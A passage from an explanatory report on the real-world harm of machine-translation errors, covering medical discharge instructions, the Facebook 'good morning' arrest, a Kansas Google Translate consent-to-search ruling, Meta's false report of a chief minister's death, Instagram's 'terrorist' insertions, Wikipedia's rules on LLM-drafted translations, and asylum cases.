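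That is probably true on average for languages such as Spanish, where nearly all the sentences are accurate, but it is not true of every sentence. A patient with only the English page may ask a relative or call the hospital, while one with a fluent translation that reads "keep taking kidney medicine" has no reason to ask. The argument is much weaker for Somali, in which 92 per cent of the machine-translated sections in Seattle had errors that could affect care.

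Researchers disagree about what a doctor should do when no translator is available. Khoong recommended giving patients the machine translation only with precautions. The first, according to the reporter Linda Carroll, was that someone should go through it with them in their own language. Khoong and colleagues also wanted patients to have the English text and an automatic warning about possible errors. Taira and colleagues advised doctors to give patients only the English instructions, have a qualified interpreter explain them, and ask the patient to repeat the plan before the interpreter hangs up. Having the patient repeat the plan could catch an error in either method, but the patient still goes home without reliable written instructions in a language they can read.

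Having a professional correct the machine's draft would solve that problem if it could be done in time. Martos and colleagues report that professional translations commonly take several days, and 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases. Yet in Brewster and colleagues' study, translating a short text from scratch took 17 minutes on average, and correcting ChatGPT's draft took seven, so most of the delay seems to come from arranging the work. Saving ten minutes will help few patients unless a translator is available when they are ready to leave.

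## Errors in policing, asylum, public information and social media

In most studies of medical translation, reviewers estimated how much harm an error could do. Court records and news reports describe cases in which people acted on a wrong translation. Most of the systems involved were neural or probably neural, although some translations were too clumsy to count as fluent.

### One Arabic word

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer. His caption was one Arabic word, *yusbihuhum*, a colloquial way of wishing people good morning. Facebook translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement.

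*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that a police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest. It also cites a Haaretz report that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The officers knew that attackers had used bulldozers before, so the photograph seemed to support the translation. They discovered the mistake while questioning the man and released him.

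Facebook's translation system was neural. Meyer (2017), in *AI Techniques Now Power All Facebook Translations*, reported that the company had switched completely from phrase-based translation in early August. Facebook's engineers wrote in *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation* that the new networks scored 11 per cent higher on BLEU on average and could use the context of the whole sentence. A one-word caption has no such context, and later tests of commercial language models also found the most hallucinations in very short texts.

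Facebook's apology did not explain the error. Readers of Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) suggested three causes. The verb has a rare dictionary sense, "to attack in the morning". It is also one letter away from a word meaning "slaughter them" and from another that can mean "hurt". Finally, Facebook's system looked up unknown words in a list built from its training data, which could have supplied a wrong sense. Nobody outside the company could check any of these theories.

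Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager, apologised to the man and his family. He said Facebook had taken steps to deal with the problem but that such mistakes "might happen from time to time", according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

In 2012, before neural translation reached the market, Danish police wrongly confronted a Kurdish man about financing terrorism because of a mistranslated text message, according to a Slate article. The article also describes a case in South Korea in which a man used a Chinese–Korean app to suggest another outing to a colleague's husband. The translation called the colleague a nightlife worker, and the husband died in the fight that followed. The article does not identify either translation system.

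### "Can I search the car?"

In September 2017 Ryan Wolting, a highway patrol trooper in Kansas, stopped a driver named Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke little English. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. Wolting testified that one question was either "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" He then found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

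Google translates "Can I search the car?" as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* *Buscar* means "to search for", so the question sounds like a request to look for the car. Google Translate turned the Spanish back into "Can I find the car?" This back-translation would have warned the trooper, although back-translation often hides a wrong word sense.

In June 2018, Judge Carlos Murguia of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas excluded the drugs from evidence in *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*.

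The first question was whether the driver had consented. The government had to prove that his consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". A camera had recorded his answers, but nobody had kept a record of the typed questions or their translations. He had said something in Spanish about looking for an object in front of the car just before the "Yeah … yeah. Go. Yes" that the government relied on. An interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times when he said he did not understand. Murguia could not tell what the driver had agreed to, and he refused to treat standing quietly by the road as consent.

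The other question was whether the trooper had made an honest and reasonable mistake, because a court can then admit the evidence anyway. The government argued that the mistake was Google's, and that an officer who knows no Spanish cannot check a human interpreter either. Murguia replied that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not for consent to an otherwise illegal search. Wolting had admitted that an interpreter would be more reliable, but he did not know that one was available.

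Two professional interpreters told the court that Google Translate was suitable only for literal translation because it could not take context into account. This describes neural systems poorly, and Google's English–Spanish system was probably neural by then, since the company had begun switching a year earlier. But the system did lack the important context, because the typed sentence did not show that a police officer was asking the question at a traffic stop.

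Other American courts have reached different conclusions. In a Texas case, *Salas Antuna*, an officer also used *buscar*, but the judge admitted the evidence. That officer had first asked in English while pointing to his eyes and the trunk, and the driver had opened it. Grosdidier (2019), in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way*, calls such rulings mixed and notes that police cannot expect interpreters on demand.

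In a later case involving a driver named Ramirez-Mendoza, the translation used *registrar*. According to Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent*, the court rejected the search partly because the government offered no evidence that the word means "to search". *Registrar* is a normal Spanish verb for searching a car, though it can also mean "to register". The court thus rejected a word that was probably right, after a different court had accepted a poor translation in the earlier case. Both rulings depended on how the drivers behaved and what the prosecutors proved, so they are a bad guide to the accuracy of the translations.

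### A chief minister's death

On 15 July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada about paying his last respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, showed users an English version that began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday multilingual star, senior actress B.", followed by a sentence about viewing her body.

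The sentence is garbled, but it opens with a clear but false statement. Kannada normally puts a description such as "who died yesterday" before the person it describes, so the phrase probably stood between the two names, and the system attached it to the wrong one. The full stop after the actress's initial may also have led the system to split the sentence.

Two days later Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem. But the next day, according to Orie's *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death*, the translation described the dead actress as paying "his last respects". The new version omitted the false announcement of the chief minister's death, but it also omitted any mention of him.

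The chief minister's office complained that many readers might not realise they were seeing an automatic translation. LatestLY's *Meta Apologises for Declaring CM Siddaramaiah Dead After Inaccurate Automatic Translation* (2025) quotes his explanation that Facebook often shows the translation by default. Readers can select the original, but the person who posted it cannot turn the translation off. South First's *Siddaramaiah raises concern regarding faulty auto-translation of Kannada content on Meta platforms* (2025) reports that the office asked Meta to suspend Kannada translation until it became reliable and to work with Kannada experts. Meta's published apology does not mention either request or identify the type of system, but Facebook had used only neural translation since 2017.

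### Words that the source did not contain

In October 2023 an Instagram user tested a fault that a Palestinian friend had told him about. He wrote "Palestinian" in his profile, followed by a Palestinian flag and the Arabic phrase for "praise be to God". Instagram's translation read "Praise be to God, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". When he removed the word "Palestinian" and the flag, Instagram translated the Arabic correctly as "Thank God", 404 Media reported.

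The error therefore depended on the combination, just as one extra word could make earlier networks hallucinate. The network may have learned to associate "Palestinian" with terrorism from its training texts, but Meta did not publish a cause. After the user publicised the fault, the output changed but still contained the word "terrorists". It became "Palestinian terrorists", the flag and "Praise be to Allah".

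Meta apologised and told the BBC it had fixed a problem that "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations". The user said the fault had lasted at least three hours, according to the BBC's *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios*. Neither report identifies the translation system, though it was very probably neural.

Additions also led Wikipedia's editors to restrict the translators paid by the Open Knowledge Association, who worked from drafts by language models. A draft about the French noble La Bourdonnaye family cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins. The editor Ilyas Lebleu looked up the page and found no mention of the family. Readers would normally take such a precise reference as a sign of care.

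404 Media reports that under a rule adopted in 2026, editors will block any of these translators who offends again after four valid warnings within six months for content that the cited sources do not support. Editors may then delete the translator's contributions unless an established editor takes responsibility for them. The rule does not ban AI translation, and when English Wikipedia prohibited language models from writing articles in March 2026, it made an exception for translating from other Wikipedias.

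The translators' working conditions may have contributed. A job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected five to 20 articles weekly, or two to eight hours each. Translators in the association's own study averaged about nine. The association's founder says it pays by the hour and sets no quota, but accepts that some of the worst cases came from people who produced unusually many articles for the time they spent.

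The association now requires translators to use a second language model to compare each finished draft with its source. The founder says that early results are good, but that the checks can fail and do not replace human review.

### Refugee and asylum cases

U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services instructed its officers in a manual to use machine translation for refugees' social media posts. The manual described free services from Google, Yahoo or Bing as "the most efficient approach", according to extracts that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2019. The manual covered only refugees whose spouse or parent already had refugee status in the United States, 1,679 of whom entered in 2017.

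A draft review of one of the agency's own pilot programmes had found that automatic translation "was not sufficient". The manual acknowledged problems with dialect and slang but left each officer to decide when to call an expert, and an officer who cannot read the language has little basis for that decision.

ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can't Replace Human Translators* includes a small test on recent tweets, which language professors compared with their own readings.

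| Meaning of the original | Machine translation |
|---|---|
| I have been spanked a lot and have also gathered a lot of love (Urdu) | "The beating is too big and the love is too windy." (Google) |
| Whose child lives in America? (Persian satire) | "When will you taste America?" (Google) |
| The same Persian tweet | "Who is the American?" (Microsoft) |

The Urdu result is odd enough to make an officer suspicious, but "Who is the American?" seems normal even though it loses the joke about Iranian officials whose children live in the West. The article does not say whether neural systems produced these translations, and it does not identify a refugee rejected because of one. The agency said that social media information would not by itself be grounds for refusing resettlement, but did not say whether officers still used the manual.

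Mistranslations have also damaged asylum applications, according to a Thomson Reuters Foundation report published by TRT World in 2023. The report's best-known figure comes from Ariel Koren, founder of Respond Crisis Translation, a collective that had translated more than 13,000 applications. Koren said one of the collective's translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40 per cent of the Afghan cases he had worked on. The estimate covers only his own cases, and people may have sought his help because something had already gone wrong, so it is not an error rate for all Afghan applications.

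The report details the case of a Brazilian man, whom it calls Carlos, who spent six months in immigration detention in California. He cannot read or write, so he dictated his application into a tablet app that translated it. His later translator, Samara Zuza, said that the form sent to the court had the wrong city and state and contained reversed sentences. She thought his first attempts to gain release were rejected because of these errors, but the report cites no court decision confirming this. It also does not name the app, and some of the errors could have come from speech recognition instead of translation.

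Google replied that it rigorously tested all 133 of its supported languages and offered the service for free. OpenAI declined to comment but pointed to its ban on using its models for high-risk government decisions, including those on asylum. The American justice department and immigration enforcement agency did not respond.

### What was missing

The table sorts the best-documented cases by the kind of error and by what might have prevented it.

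| Case | Error | What was missing | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest over "good morning" | Wrong word or sense | An Arabic reader | The police, during questioning |
| Kansas car search | Wrong word sense | An interpreter and a record of the questions | The defence, in court |
| Chief minister's death | Wrong person, then an omission | The source text on screen and a clear warning | The chief minister's office |
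| Instagram profiles | Addition | A check by an Arabic reader | A user |
| Wikipedia articles | Additions and swapped references | A careful comparison with the source | Volunteer editors |
| Carlos's application | Wrong names and reversed sentences | A bilingual reader before submission | A human translator |

Having the source text on screen helps only people who can read it. The Israeli police could see the Arabic, and one Language Log reader noticed that Facebook had invited people to rate the translation through a link below it. A general notice that a translation is automatic would not have alerted the officers to this error. Asking a colleague who knew Arabic would have taken little time.

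### Errors that nobody reported

These cases show that mistranslations have led to a wrongful arrest and to false public statements about people, but not how often this happens. Facebook produced 4.5 billion translations a day in 2017. At a hypothetical rate of one dangerous error per million translations, there would have been 4,500 such errors a day, and newspapers would have reported almost none of them.

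The errors that become public are not a representative sample. The Palestinian worker could explain what he had written, and a chief minister can get an answer from Meta. But an asylum seeker may never see the English version of a statement, and ProPublica reports that rejected refugees usually receive little explanation. An error that turned a real threat into a greeting would be even less likely to emerge, because the police would have no reason to question anyone.

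Almost no omissions appear in these reports, and the clearest example is in Meta's corrected translation. But in human evaluations of neural translation, omissions were more common than additions, and readers without the source noticed few of them. Their rarity in the news is therefore weak evidence that they do little harm.

Public bodies may not be looking for these errors. In March 2020 Neil Coulson's company, CommSOFT, which develops technology to make machine translation safer, asked 68 large British public organisations about their use of consumer translation tools. Coulson told Slate that none had a policy on these tools or monitored how staff used them.
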